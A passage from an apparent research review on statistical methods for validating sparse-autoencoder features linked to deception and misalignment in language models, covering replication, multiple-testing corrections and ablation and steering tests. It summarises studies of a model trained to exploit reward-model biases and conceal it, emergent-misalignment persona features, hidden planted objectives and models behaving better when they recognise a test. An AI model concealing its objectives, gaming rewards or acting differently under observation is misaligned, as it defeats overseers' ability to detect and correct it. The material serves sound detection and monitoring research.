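| The same variant, or one that always accompanies it | The same feature, or a counterpart chosen by a rule fixed in advance |
| The same direction of effect | The feature is again more active on deceptive transcripts |
| A similar population first, then others | The same model and kind of text first, then others |
| A joint analysis | One test using both the old and the new transcripts |
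| Publication of failures | Results for every hit that the researcher tested again |

Failure to replicate in a different population does not necessarily refute the original finding. Variants of the gene TCF7L2, for instance, are linked to diabetes in some populations but not always in others. Likewise, a feature that detects deception in role-play but not in customer support may be real, but the researcher should make a narrower claim about it.

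The working group also said that a failure to replicate is meaningful only if the new study used the same trait and a comparable population, and had enough power to find the effect. Suppose a researcher retests 55 hits on 500 new transcripts per group, with a Bonferroni correction for the 55 tests. A feature with a true d of 0.24 would fail the retest about 32% of the time. With 1,000 per group, it would fail about 2% of the time.

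A joint analysis increases power because it keeps the first set of results. In the earlier scan of 32,768 features, 100 were linked to deception with a d of 0.24. If the researcher carries forward every feature with a p-value below 0.001, about 69 real features and 33 false ones reach the second stage. Testing these 102 on 500 new transcripts per group, with Bonferroni for 102 tests, would confirm about 43 real features. Combining both sets of transcripts, with Bonferroni for all 32,768 tests, would confirm about 59 real features.

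The researcher should still report the second result separately. The combined estimate tends to be too high (the winner's curse) because it includes the scores that got the feature selected. A confound in the first set could also push a feature over the joint threshold without any support from the second set.

### Splitting the data and fixing the plan

When new transcripts are not available, the researcher can divide the existing ones into a discovery set and a confirmation set. The split should keep all transcripts from one prompt or scenario together, or near-copies will end up in both sets. The confirmation set can be used only once. If the researcher looks at the results, changes how the scan averages over tokens and tests again on the same set, that set has become discovery data.

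A plan fixed in advance prevents this. For a scan, the plan would specify the features to retest, the score, the method of averaging over tokens, the cutoff, and the result that would count as a failure.

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, a study of image models, Li (2026) used 4,000 images to train each set of dictionaries, 500 to make predictions and another 500 to score them, then repeated the scoring on 500 fresh images. Before measuring the main results, Li fixed three comparisons and the margin that each had to exceed. The first exceeded its margin in all three settings, though only narrowly in one. The second did so in only one setting, by a single pair of features out of 2,560, and in none on the fresh images. The third was meant to test whether matching features kept the same name, but too few features had names for this.

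Li also marked every analysis added after seeing the results. One of these started with eight pairs of features for which a prediction had been wrong in the same way on four batches of images. On another, independent set of images, the error recurred for only one of the eight pairs.

### Replication in at least two datasets

Requiring a p-value below 0.05 in at least two of several datasets is too lenient a test of replication. Suppose a feature tracks a formatting quirk in one of four datasets and has no link to deception in the other three. It will almost certainly pass in the dataset with the quirk, and it has a 14% chance of passing in at least one of the others by luck. With 19 others, the chance would be 62%.

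In 2008, the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller described a general method that avoids this. For "at least two", the null hypothesis is that the feature is linked to the concept in at most one of the n datasets. The researcher sets aside the smallest p-value and multiplies the second smallest by n − 1:

p = (n − 1) × p₍₂₎

If at most one link is real, the second-smallest p-value can be small only when an unlinked dataset produces a small one by chance. Multiplying by n − 1 corrects for the number of datasets that could do so.

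For p-values of 0.000001, 0.004, 0.03 and 0.40, the result is 3 × 0.004 = 0.012, which supports replication. For 0.000000001, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60, it is 3 × 0.20 = 0.60, which doesn't support replication even though the first p-value is tiny. The p-values should be one-sided, so that effects in opposite directions don't count as agreement. The researcher can then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg rule to the results for all the features tested.

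Checking whether a hit recurs across datasets can't detect a fault that the datasets share. If the same language model wrote the deceptive transcripts in every dataset, a feature that responds to that model's style could pass in all of them. Recurrence in two datasets with different origins may therefore be better evidence than recurrence in ten with the same origin.

### How much should two searches overlap?

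Researchers have measured recurrence most thoroughly for circuits, which are small sets of a model's internal connections that are supposed to account for one behaviour. To find a circuit, researchers typically replace a connection's signal with the signal from an altered input, measure how much the output changes, average this over many inputs, and keep the connections with the largest average effect.

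Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated such searches on three simple language tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement (the bootstrap) and searched for the circuit each time. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections found in both circuits divided by the number found in either, and the average was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their connections.

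Much of the variation comes from the individual scores. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection varied between inputs by about half its average. The fast approximations used in most searches varied more, often by more than their own average.

The researcher's settings mattered even more. For a task about comparing years, one method found a circuit of 28 connections in the instruction-tuned Llama model, and a variant of it found a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Yet they were almost equally accurate, disagreeing with the full model on 19% and 20% of inputs, so either would have looked convincing if reported alone.

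Average overlap was higher, at about 0.79 to 0.80, when Méloux and colleagues drew new datasets or paraphrased the prompts. This is surprising because two resamples of one dataset normally differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size. The tasks were also simple, and the overlap index weights minor and major connections equally. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

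Two scans can have low overlap even when most of their hits are real, because each has limited power and misses many real features. Suppose two independent scans each find 50 of 100 real features, plus five or six false hits. If all the real features are equally easy to detect, the scans will share about 25 hits and have a Jaccard index of only about 0.29, even though about 90% of the hits on each list are real.

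For a feature scan, the researcher could resample the transcripts and report how often each hit returns. A hit right at the cutoff will return about half the time, and a hit whose z-score is one point above a fixed cutoff will return about 84% of the time. A hit caused by a confound will return too, since every resample comes from the same transcripts.

### Do retrained dictionaries contain the same features?

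A feature may exist only because of how training happened to go, and testing it on new transcripts cannot show whether it does. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the features of two SAEs one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible, once by the directions that detect each feature and once by the directions that reconstruct the activations. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

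Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their features, and dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. If hits were no more stable than other features, the 30% rate would mean that only 16 or 17 of the 55 hits in the running example had a counterpart in a retrained dictionary.

The amount of overlap depends on the SAE's design. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and SAEs with the older penalty on total activation overlapped more than those that keep a fixed number of features active. A feature with a good description can also fail to recur. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1, but the closest feature in the other dictionary was unrelated.

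In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another SAE. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. More training reduced this unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%.

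Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words. But these results are averages over ordinary text, and a feature for specialised hazardous knowledge could have almost no effect on average and still matter when the subject comes up.

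The unstable features from one SAE together spanned nearly the same subspace (the set of all combinations of their directions) as those from another, so they were not just noise. In an artificial example of how this can happen, the researchers built activations from 100 known features, 80 with directions of their own and 20 confined to a single plane. The SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many pairs of directions can serve as axes for a plane, and each run produced different ones. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

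An SAE can reconstruct activations well while its features are still changing with more training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, but only 2% of features met the same strict matching rule, rising to 29% at 50 million tokens.

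### Matching a hit across dictionaries

To replicate a hit in a second dictionary, the researcher needs to choose the hit's counterpart before looking at the deception labels. Searching the second dictionary for anything that separates deceptive from honest transcripts is a new scan with thousands of tests, and the best result provides little evidence about the original hit.

The researcher also needs new transcripts. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* that matched features in Pythia-70M were mostly active on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90. If a feature passed the first scan because of chance patterns in the transcripts, its counterpart would probably pass on them too.

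A hit with no counterpart in the second dictionary has not necessarily failed, because its information might be split among several features there. To test this, the researcher can take the features that best reconstruct the hit's direction, again without using the labels, and check whether together they predict deception in new transcripts. If they do, the claim should be about the group rather than the original feature.

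Training several large dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from a single one. Using six simple measurements, they ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% using only how often a feature was active. The best single measurement was how similar a feature's direction was to those of its ten nearest neighbours. Features with more similar neighbours were more stable, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The predictions were less accurate for GPT-2 and for dictionaries at a different stage of training, so they can help prioritise hits but can't replace a second dictionary.

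Researchers who want to switch off a feature also need to know whether switching off its counterpart has the same effect. Li tested this in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. A pair passed if the two features' effects on the output differed by at most half the size of the first feature's effect. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, 12%, 41% or 70% of matched pairs passed. No pair passed when Li used dictionaries with random directions or shuffled the matches.

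Similar directions were not enough. In one layer of DINOv2, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though they met the usual 0.7 threshold in both comparisons. A formula that Li used to predict the outcome helps to explain this. It measures the squared difference between what the two features add at their own layer, relative to the first feature's contribution:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ measures how closely their activations agree across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall activation strengths. A pair passes if its error is 0.25 or less. When the strengths are equal, the error is about 0.20 if c and ρ are both 0.95, and 0.38 if both are 0.90. If c is 0.7, the error can't fall below 0.51 even if the activations agree perfectly. The usual matching threshold is therefore too loose for this purpose in image models, though language models may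 differ.

### A search of a deliberately deceptive model

Anthropic's open-source deceptive test model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to exploit biases in the reward models that score its answers and to hide that it does so. Hoffend's *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* follows up an earlier search of this model for features linked to concealment.

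The search used 3,573 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, but one concealed the model's objective and the other confessed it. Hoffend ran each response, without its prompt, through the model, averaged the layer 50 activations over all the response's tokens, and passed the average to an SAE with 65,536 features. After Bonferroni correction, 43 features differed significantly between the concealing and confessing responses.

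Chance is unlikely to explain the strongest of these results, but the differences are small. The most significant published example has a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻³⁰, which corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.27. If the feature's scores followed a bell curve, a random concealing response would score higher than a random confession only about 58% of the time. Another feature is listed as passing, but its p-value of 0.0000045 is above the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.00000076.

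Only 54 features, including the 43, had a p-value below 0.001, fewer than the roughly 65 that chance alone would produce in a well-calibrated scan of 65,536 active features. One possible reason is that averaging before using the SAE left most features inactive. Another is that Hoffend used a test for independent groups, which is usually too cautious for paired data. Hoffend later acknowledged that a paired test would be more appropriate.

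The difference disappeared when the search averaged over the whole conversation instead of the response alone. Hoffend concluded that the signal is specific to the response, but dilution is a simpler explanation. Both halves of a pair share the same prompt, so including it shrinks the difference, while variation between prompts adds noise. Running the model on the full conversation but averaging over only the response tokens would distinguish the two explanations. It would also show how the features behave when the model has seen the question.

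The most useful check ran the same responses through other versions of the model. This table shows how much higher each feature's average activation was on concealing responses than on confessions:

| Feature | Original Llama | After learning about the biases | After training to exploit them | After training to resist questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6725: stock phrases about being an AI | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
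| 53054: praise followed by deflection | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 33404 | about 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 57634 | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

The text is identical in every column, so changes across a row must come from the model. Feature 6725 showed little difference until the last training stage, which suggests that this stage changed how the model processes such phrases. Half of the final difference for feature 53054 was already present in the original Llama, which had no training in concealment. The difference for feature 57634, which had not passed the correction, changed direction twice, so it would fail the geneticists' test of consistency.

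None of this is a replication in new data. The search's summary mentions replication across independent dataset releases, but the detailed results cover only one set of concealing and confessing responses. A second dataset, about exploiting the biases rather than concealing that exploitation, showed no difference. That supports a link to the first dataset, but the link could be to concealment or to the wording of these particular responses. The first dataset also marks the concealing responses as preferred, which suggests that it was used in the final stage of training.

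A stronger test would use the model's own responses to new prompts. It would include honest answers with the same stock phrases and praise, and test only the 43 features, in the direction already found. The SAE was trained on the original Llama, so a second dictionary trained on the deceptive model could show whether the first missed anything.

### Comparing different model families

Versions of one model can share a dictionary, but unrelated models have activations of different sizes and no common directions. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) trained one dictionary jointly on four models, with the same feature activations but separate directions for each model. To add a fifth model, they kept the features fixed and fitted only its directions. They then trained a second dictionary on what the shared one failed to reconstruct in the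 new model.

The test used Mistral and Qwen models that had been given hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. The second dictionary ranked a feature for the planted objective first in all six runs, three for each model. In Mistral, neither an ordinary SAE nor a crosscoder did this.

However, a feature in the second dictionary may not be unique to the new model. The shared dictionary left 31% to 53% of the variance unexplained even in the models it was trained on, so a concept it missed in all four could appear new in the fifth. Before calling such a feature model-specific, a researcher should train the same kind of second dictionary on the original four models and look for a counterpart.

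## Does changing the component change what the model does?

A feature can pass a corrected test and recur in new data, yet not help cause the behaviour it accompanies. Suppose a feature is active whenever a model deceives someone, but no later layer uses it. A monitor could still rely on it, because detection needs only a dependable association, but switching it off would not change the model's behaviour. Researchers who want to control a model therefore have to intervene on its features, either by ablation, which removes a feature's contribution, or by steering.

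### Why activation data is not enough

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that activation data cannot in general determine what an intervention will do. For example, suppose a model has two internal numbers, and on every prompt the researcher collects, the second number is zero and the output equals the first. These data fit both a model that ignores the second number and a model that adds five times the second number to its output. If the researcher raises the second number by 1, the output stays the same in the first model and rises by 5 in the second. No correlation, p-value or knockoff statistic computed from the original data can distinguish the two models, because both produce the same data.

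The proof generalises this. A set of prompts varies the activations only along certain directions. If an intervention moves the activations even partly outside those directions, the data from those prompts are compatible with an effect of any size, positive or negative.

The quantity that Guo and colleagues want to know is the intervention's average first-order effect:

α(Δ) = E[Δ(H)ᵀ∇F(H)]

Here H is the list of activations on a prompt, F(H) is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the right answer, and Δ(H) is the change the intervention makes to the activations. The gradient ∇F(H) measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation. Multiplying each activation's change by its sensitivity and summing the products predicts the effect on one prompt, and E averages over prompts. A scan records H and the output, but not the gradient.

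The proof would not apply if the prompts varied the activations in every direction, but real experiments are far from that. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, so their activations could vary along at most ten directions. Nearly all of a typical steering push lay outside those directions.

Association can mislead even with unlimited data. Suppose two features always have equal activations, and the output depends only on the second, rising by 1 for each unit increase. Regressing the output on the first feature also gives a slope of 1, even though steering that feature does nothing. A scan for association would rank the two features equally, and both associations would replicate in every new batch of prompts.

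### Predicting an intervention from gradients

Someone with access to the model's weights can calculate the gradient directly. One backward pass, the calculation developers use in training, gives the output's sensitivity to every activation. For 1,000 prompts, 1,000 backward passes are enough to estimate the effect of every feature in a dictionary. Ablating 32,768 features one at a time on the same prompts would take about 33 million runs.

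Guo and colleagues tested these estimates on four models, using tasks such as naming capitals, recalling birthplaces and adding numbers. They ablated single features and checked whether the estimates correctly predicted if the answer would become more or less likely. They compared the estimates with a linear probe, here a regression of the output on the feature's activation at the last token.

| Model | Gradient had the right sign | Probe had the right sign |
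|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% |

The probes appear to do worse than chance because the researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong. A probe that reads only the last token predicts zero whenever the feature is inactive there, even if ablation removes the feature from earlier tokens. Probes that averaged over all the tokens in the prompt mostly avoided this problem, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the gradient estimate in 16% to 54% of cases.

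Gradients also have limits because they describe the effects of small changes. When Guo and colleagues pushed features to five times their highest observed activation, the measured response differed from the gradient estimate by more than half for most features chosen by a statistical importance test. Anthropic pushed the secrecy feature in Claude 3 Sonnet by a similar amount, so a gradient might have predicted its effect poorly.

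Guo and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, which controls the false discovery rate, to the results of that importance test. For one task, the rule selected 39 features in Gemma 2 9B. The model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top-ranked feature raised this to 0.353, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers chose this example after seeing their overall results, but a broader comparison showed the same pattern. Across 28 combinations of model and task, they pushed each selected feature by its highest observed activation. The top-ranked feature had the largest effect in only three combinations, about as many as random ranking would produce. Ranking by gradient put the feature with the largest effect first in 16.

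Guo and colleagues object that methods for controlling selection errors, including Enkhbayar's knockoffs, do not test an intervention's effect. This is correct for methods that select features by association. The group also applies the objection to Khera's sequential ablation tests, but it is weaker there because ablation is itself an intervention.

Error-controlled selection can still be useful despite this objection. When the researchers ablated whole sets of up to ten features, sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than the error-controlled sets in 23 of the 28 combinations, but the average advantage was uncertain enough that it could have come from the particular tasks. Guo and colleagues recommend discovery statistics for finding candidates.

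### How often do associated features have an effect?

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures how often a strong association comes with a matching effect. The researchers trained four SAEs on two small Pythia models and defined each feature's concept as the next token most over-represented when the feature was active. A feature's enrichment is that token's frequency when the feature is active divided by its overall frequency. A feature needed an enrichment above 4 to pass.

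The team divided 1,200 text sequences into three parts, using the first 60% to train the SAEs, the next 20% to determine each feature's token, and the last 20% to test the ablations. The parts came from different articles, which revealed how narrow some associations were. Of the 600 most enriched features selected, 118 had the same token, the "send" in "Townsend". It appeared 140 times in the second part, all in one article, and never in the third. The team dropped 191 features whose tokens were too rare to test and four with no suitable control, which left 405.

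Enrichment passed an initial check by rejecting all 16 meaningless features that the researchers constructed. These were random directions, features with shuffled coordinates, noisy copies of real features, and features that were almost never active. The check was easy, though, and the researchers concede that the set "tests little". None of the 16 scored above 1.2, while the real features used to make the noisy copies scored 137 to 187.

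The ablation test used the statistic

S = (ΔL_C − ΔL_other) / standard error

where ΔL_C is the increase in the model's prediction error in places where the feature's token comes next, and ΔL_other is the increase everywhere else. The subtraction removes general damage. Ablation supported a feature if S was above 1.96 and ΔL_C was positive. Each feature also had three matched controls, which were active about as often and as strongly but had different tokens. The team tested them on the original feature's token.

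Ablation supported 45% of the 405 features and 0.5% of the matched controls. The control figure is this low partly because it counts a case only when at least two of the three controls passed. With one control per feature, the rate was 2%, close to the 2.5% expected by chance. By either measure, enrichment is highly informative about influence. But over half of the strongly enriched features failed the test even for the token that defined them, and the failure rate for a broad concept such as deception could be quite different.

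The researchers changed several parts of the method after seeing their first results, including the data split, the definition of a concept and the number of controls. The first version supported 46% of features and 7% of controls, so the changes probably did not create the main finding. Counting the features with too little text as failures would reduce the 45% to 31%.

### What a failed ablation means

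Some of the features that failed may have had effects that the test missed. To measure the test's sensitivity, the researchers ablated directions that should matter, calculated from the gradient of each token's score. The test detected 90% of them in the smaller model. In the larger model, it detected 55% at one layer and 7% at the other, where removing the direction usually harmed other predictions more than the intended one. Failed tests in the larger model are therefore hard to interpret. In the smaller model, ablation supported 40% of features and none of the controls.

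Even a sensitivity of 90% applies only to effects as strong as those of the gradient directions. An SAE feature with a weaker effect could fail the test more often.

The team also did the opposite, activating each feature where it was normally inactive. This supported 65% of the features, including 100 of the 222 that ablation had not supported. In total, 70% of the features had support from at least one of the two interventions. Activation had no matched controls, so some of its results may reflect general disturbance to the model. Removing a feature can have little effect because another component does the same job, or because the test texts rarely activate it. Activating that feature can still change the output.

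### OpenAI's search for misalignment features

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car repairs, can make it behave maliciously on unrelated topics. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the features responsible for it in OpenAI's GPT-4o, using 44 prompts designed to bring out such behaviour.

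| Stage | Features left | How the team chose them | What it compared them with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dictionary | 2.1 million | | |
| Ranking | 1,000 | Largest average rise in activation across nine misaligned models | The model before fine-tuning |
| First steering | 40 | Most misaligned answers at one fixed strength | The other candidates at the same strength |
| Second steering | 10 | Most misaligned answers at the strongest push that left at most 10% of answers incoherent | The other 39 candidates |

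The team then steered misaligned models away from each of the ten features, which reduced the models' misalignment. The feature with the strongest effect, labeled "toxic persona", is active on the speech of morally questionable characters and on prompts that ask a chatbot to play an unrestricted villain. Several others relate to sarcasm.

The search did not rely on p-values. Its stages reused the same 44 prompts, and the final ten features were the best of 1,000, so their measured effects are probably too high (the winner's curse). But several later results make luck an unlikely explanation for the toxic persona feature. Its activation separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the training topics in the main experiments. Steering the original model towards the feature also made the incorrect advice easier for the model to predict, and almost all the correct advice harder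 to predict. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice could therefore strengthen the feature simply by reducing prediction error.

The ranking was useful but imprecise. Four of the ten features were among the top 100, compared with the one expected if rank didn't matter. The other six ranked between 249th and 573rd, so a team that steered only the top 100 would have missed them. Wang and colleagues also point out that their case was unusually easy because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, had prompts that triggered it, and could grade it automatically.

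The selection procedure did not include randomly chosen features, so it could not show how often pushing a model strongly along an ordinary direction makes it malicious. The other candidates provide a partial comparison, but the team had selected all of them because their activation rose.

### The same search with random features

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search on four open models and added random features. They also improved the ranking by comparing each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject, rather than with the original model. Features that rise after any training on medical questions, for example, should then largely cancel out.

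The researchers took the 200 features that rose most in each subject and picked those whose descriptions suggested jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm or similar themes. They steered 126 features, and 25 of them (20%) induced misalignment. Steering the strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

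For comparison, the researchers steered 50 random features per model from the same pool of features that had risen. They recorded each feature's highest misalignment rate with at most 10% of answers incoherent:

| Model | Average for selected features | Average for random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

This is a demanding comparison because the random features had also become more active in misaligned models. The selected features had a small advantage because the team tried extra steering strengths on promising ones, but that can't plausibly explain gaps this large. A feature's description therefore helped predict how much steering it would affect the model, while the size of its rise in activation did not correlate with that effect.

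Random controls matter just as much when researchers suppress a representation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes experiments that inhibited the model's internal representations of being in a test, both in honeypot scenarios, which tempt a model to misbehave, and in longer audits. If a model behaves worse afterwards, it may have been behaving well partly because it recognised the test. General disruption could also explain the worse behaviour, and researchers can check for this by inhibiting random directions by the same amount.

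### Hazardous knowledge and bias

In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from small Gemma models. They measured success with multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. Setting the activations of biology features to zero was ineffective, but setting them to negative values made the models get some of the questions wrong, with little effect on other subjects. Changing many features at once removed more knowledge, but its side effects were at least as large as those of an existing unlearning method.

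A test based only on ordinary ablation would have ruled out these features. But the effect of setting them to negative values doesn't prove that the models normally rely on them, because the SAE would never produce activations below zero. A wrong answer to a multiple-choice question also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

Ablation worked better in a study of gender bias. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on a small Pythia model's activations to distinguish biographies of professors from those of nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. The researchers used gradient-based estimates to find the features that influenced its answers, examined what each one responded to, and ablated those unrelated to profession.

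On biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated, the ablation raised the classifier's accuracy on profession from about 62% to 88% and reduced how often its answers matched the person's gender from 87% to about 54%. This is strong evidence because the test data separated the bias from the legitimate signal, and both changed in the predicted direction. However, the bias was in a classifier built on the model, and biases in a model's own writing may be harder to isolate.

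### Correcting for the number of interventions

Intervention tests produce false hits for the same reason scans do. The cutoff of 1.96 in the enrichment study lets through about 2.5% of features with no specific effect. With 405 features tested, at most about ten of the 183 results that ablation supported would be false, or roughly 5%. The lack of a correction did little harm there because so many of the effects were real, but as with scans, it would do more harm if real effects were rare.

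Steering each feature at several strengths increases the number of tests. Suppose a researcher steers 1,000 features that have no effect, at ten strengths each, and grades 240 answers per strength. If the model gives one misaligned answer in 240 on average, about six of the 10,000 tests will still show a misalignment rate of 2.5% or more (at least six answers in 240). Chance could therefore easily make a feature seem to induce misalignment 2% or 3% of the time, though it could not produce a rate of 62%.

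Scanning first makes the correction much less strict. If the researcher ablates only the 55 hits from a scan, on fresh prompts, Bonferroni needs to cover only 55 tests, and the cutoff for a one-sided z-score is about 3.1 instead of 4.7 for the whole dictionary. As in a scan, every version of a test counts towards the correction. Ablating each of the 55 hits and steering it at three strengths, with two behaviours graded each time, makes 440 tests.

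The correction also applies to comparisons between methods. Guo and colleagues compared the gradient-chosen sets with sets chosen in five other ways. Their advantage over sets chosen by a difference in averages was significant at the 95% level when tested alone, but not after a Bonferroni correction for the five comparisons.

### When other components do the same job

No correction helps when the true effect of an ablation is zero because the model has a backup. In the earlier network whose output is 1 if either of two nodes is 1, ablating the nodes one at a time would make both look irrelevant, however many prompts the researcher used. Gradients can mislead in the same way. If the output is at its maximum, a small reduction in either node leaves it there, so both gradients are zero.

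The open-model experiments also show that a feature can cause a behaviour without being necessary for it. Vetter and colleagues found that turning down the features that most strongly induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it from misaligned models. This may be because fine-tuning had strengthened several features, any of which could keep the behaviour going. Redundant features could also explain why Llama kept lying in the party game when researchers turned down individual deception features.

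Ablating components together can expose a backup, but it greatly increases the number of possible tests. There are 1,485 pairs among 55 hits and about 537 million among 32,768 features. A researcher can limit the number of tests by grouping features with similar directions or activations before looking at any ablation results, and testing each group once. The matched controls should be groups of the same size with similar total activity, because removing more features does more general damage.

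## How should a scan weigh missed dangers against false alarms?

Controlling the false discovery rate limits the share of reported hits that are false, but not the number of real features the scan misses. In the running example, the Benjamini–Hochberg rule at q = 0.10 finds about 50 of the 100 linked features when their true d is 0.24, but only about eight when it is 0.18. The same guarantee holds in both cases, and it would hold even for a scan that reported nothing, because the false share of an empty list counts as zero.

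### What an empty list means

Suppose 100 of the 32,768 features are linked to deception, each with a true d of 0.10. With 500 transcripts per group, the rule returns an empty list about 80% of the time. It would return one 90% of the time if no feature were linked, so an empty list is almost no evidence against links this weak.

An empty list is more informative if the researcher also reports the smallest effect the scan could detect. In this scan, a single linked feature would need a d of about 0.35 to have an 80% chance of being a hit. With 5,000 transcripts per group, a d of 0.11 would be enough. The researcher can check these figures by adding an artificial signal of known size to one feature's scores and seeing how often the scan finds it.

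Anthropic had a similar experience with tests of behaviour. Before letting staff use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as an agent, the company tested it for misalignment for 24 hours and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic reports in the model's April 2026 system card that the most concerning behaviours emerged only later, during monitored internal use. One reason was that many of the worst behaviours were rare. If a behaviour occurs in one transcript in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

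### Features that are too rare to pass

Suppose a feature is active in 10 of the 500 deceptive transcripts and in none of the honest ones. Its two-sided p-value is about 0.002, well above the cutoff of 0.00017 in a scan with 55 hits. To pass, it would have to be active in at least 14 deceptive transcripts. If its true rate is 2%, it will reach that number in only about 13% of scans. Yet such a feature could be valuable, for instance if it detects one unusual kind of deception and almost never gives a false alarm.

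Researchers often discard rarely active features before testing, which makes the problem worse. Suppose a researcher keeps only the 8,192 features that are active in at least 5% of transcripts. With 55 hits, the cutoff rises to 0.00067, so common features pass more easily. The rare feature would have failed the new cutoff too, but without a test it has no p-value that could prompt someone to look again.

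A less harmful filter removes only features that are active in too few transcripts to pass under any arrangement of the labels. This scan loses no discoveries by removing them. The researcher should report them as untested, because the scan could not have linked them to deception.

### Ways to miss fewer features

This table shows the approximate chance of finding a feature that is active in 2% of deceptive transcripts and in no honest ones, assuming that 100 other features are linked to deception with a d of 0.24 and that q is 0.10.

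| Design | Chance of finding the feature | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One scan, 500 transcripts per group | 13% | |
| One scan, 1,000 per group | 96% | Twice as many transcripts |
| Screen at p < 0.01 on 500 per group, then test the survivors on 500 new ones | 68% | Twice as many transcripts |
| One scan, 500 per group, with extra weight on this feature | 54% | Less power for other features |
| One scan, 500 per group, on a kind of deception where the feature is active 10% of the time | Nearly 100% | Other kinds of deception are missed |

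**A lenient screen followed by strict confirmation** leaves far fewer tests to correct for in the second stage. About 89 of the 100 more common features pass the screen, along with 327 false ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule then confirms about 83 real features and seven false ones. Analysing both sets of transcripts together has more power, as in a replication study, and would find about 96 real features. Two stages make more sense when the second test takes extra compute for each feature, as ablation does, or when the new transcripts come from a different source and could expose a confound.

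**Weighting** makes it easier for plausible features to pass and harder for the rest. The researcher gives each feature a weight, with the weights averaging one, and divides its p-value by that weight before applying the rule. Suppose 1,000 plausible features get a weight of 20, which leaves about 0.4 for each of the others. The rare feature's p-value falls from 0.002 to 0.0001, so it passes. If the cutoff stays at 0.00017, power for features with a d of 0.24 rises from 51% to 81% among the plausible features and falls to 42% among the rest.

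Poorly chosen weights reduce power but do not by themselves invalidate the error guarantee, as long as the researcher sets them without looking at the scores. Feature labels may be a poor guide for choosing weights, since DeLeeuw and colleagues found that several features labelled as deception were inactive during most lies. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, also describe penalty weights, which make a false hit on a more important hypothesis count for more in the error rate.

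Targeted texts can help more than a larger general collection, but the researcher has to guess which kind of deception to look for. The honest transcripts must cover the same subject as the deceptive ones, or the scan will return features for that subject rather than deception.

### How lenient should a safety scan be?

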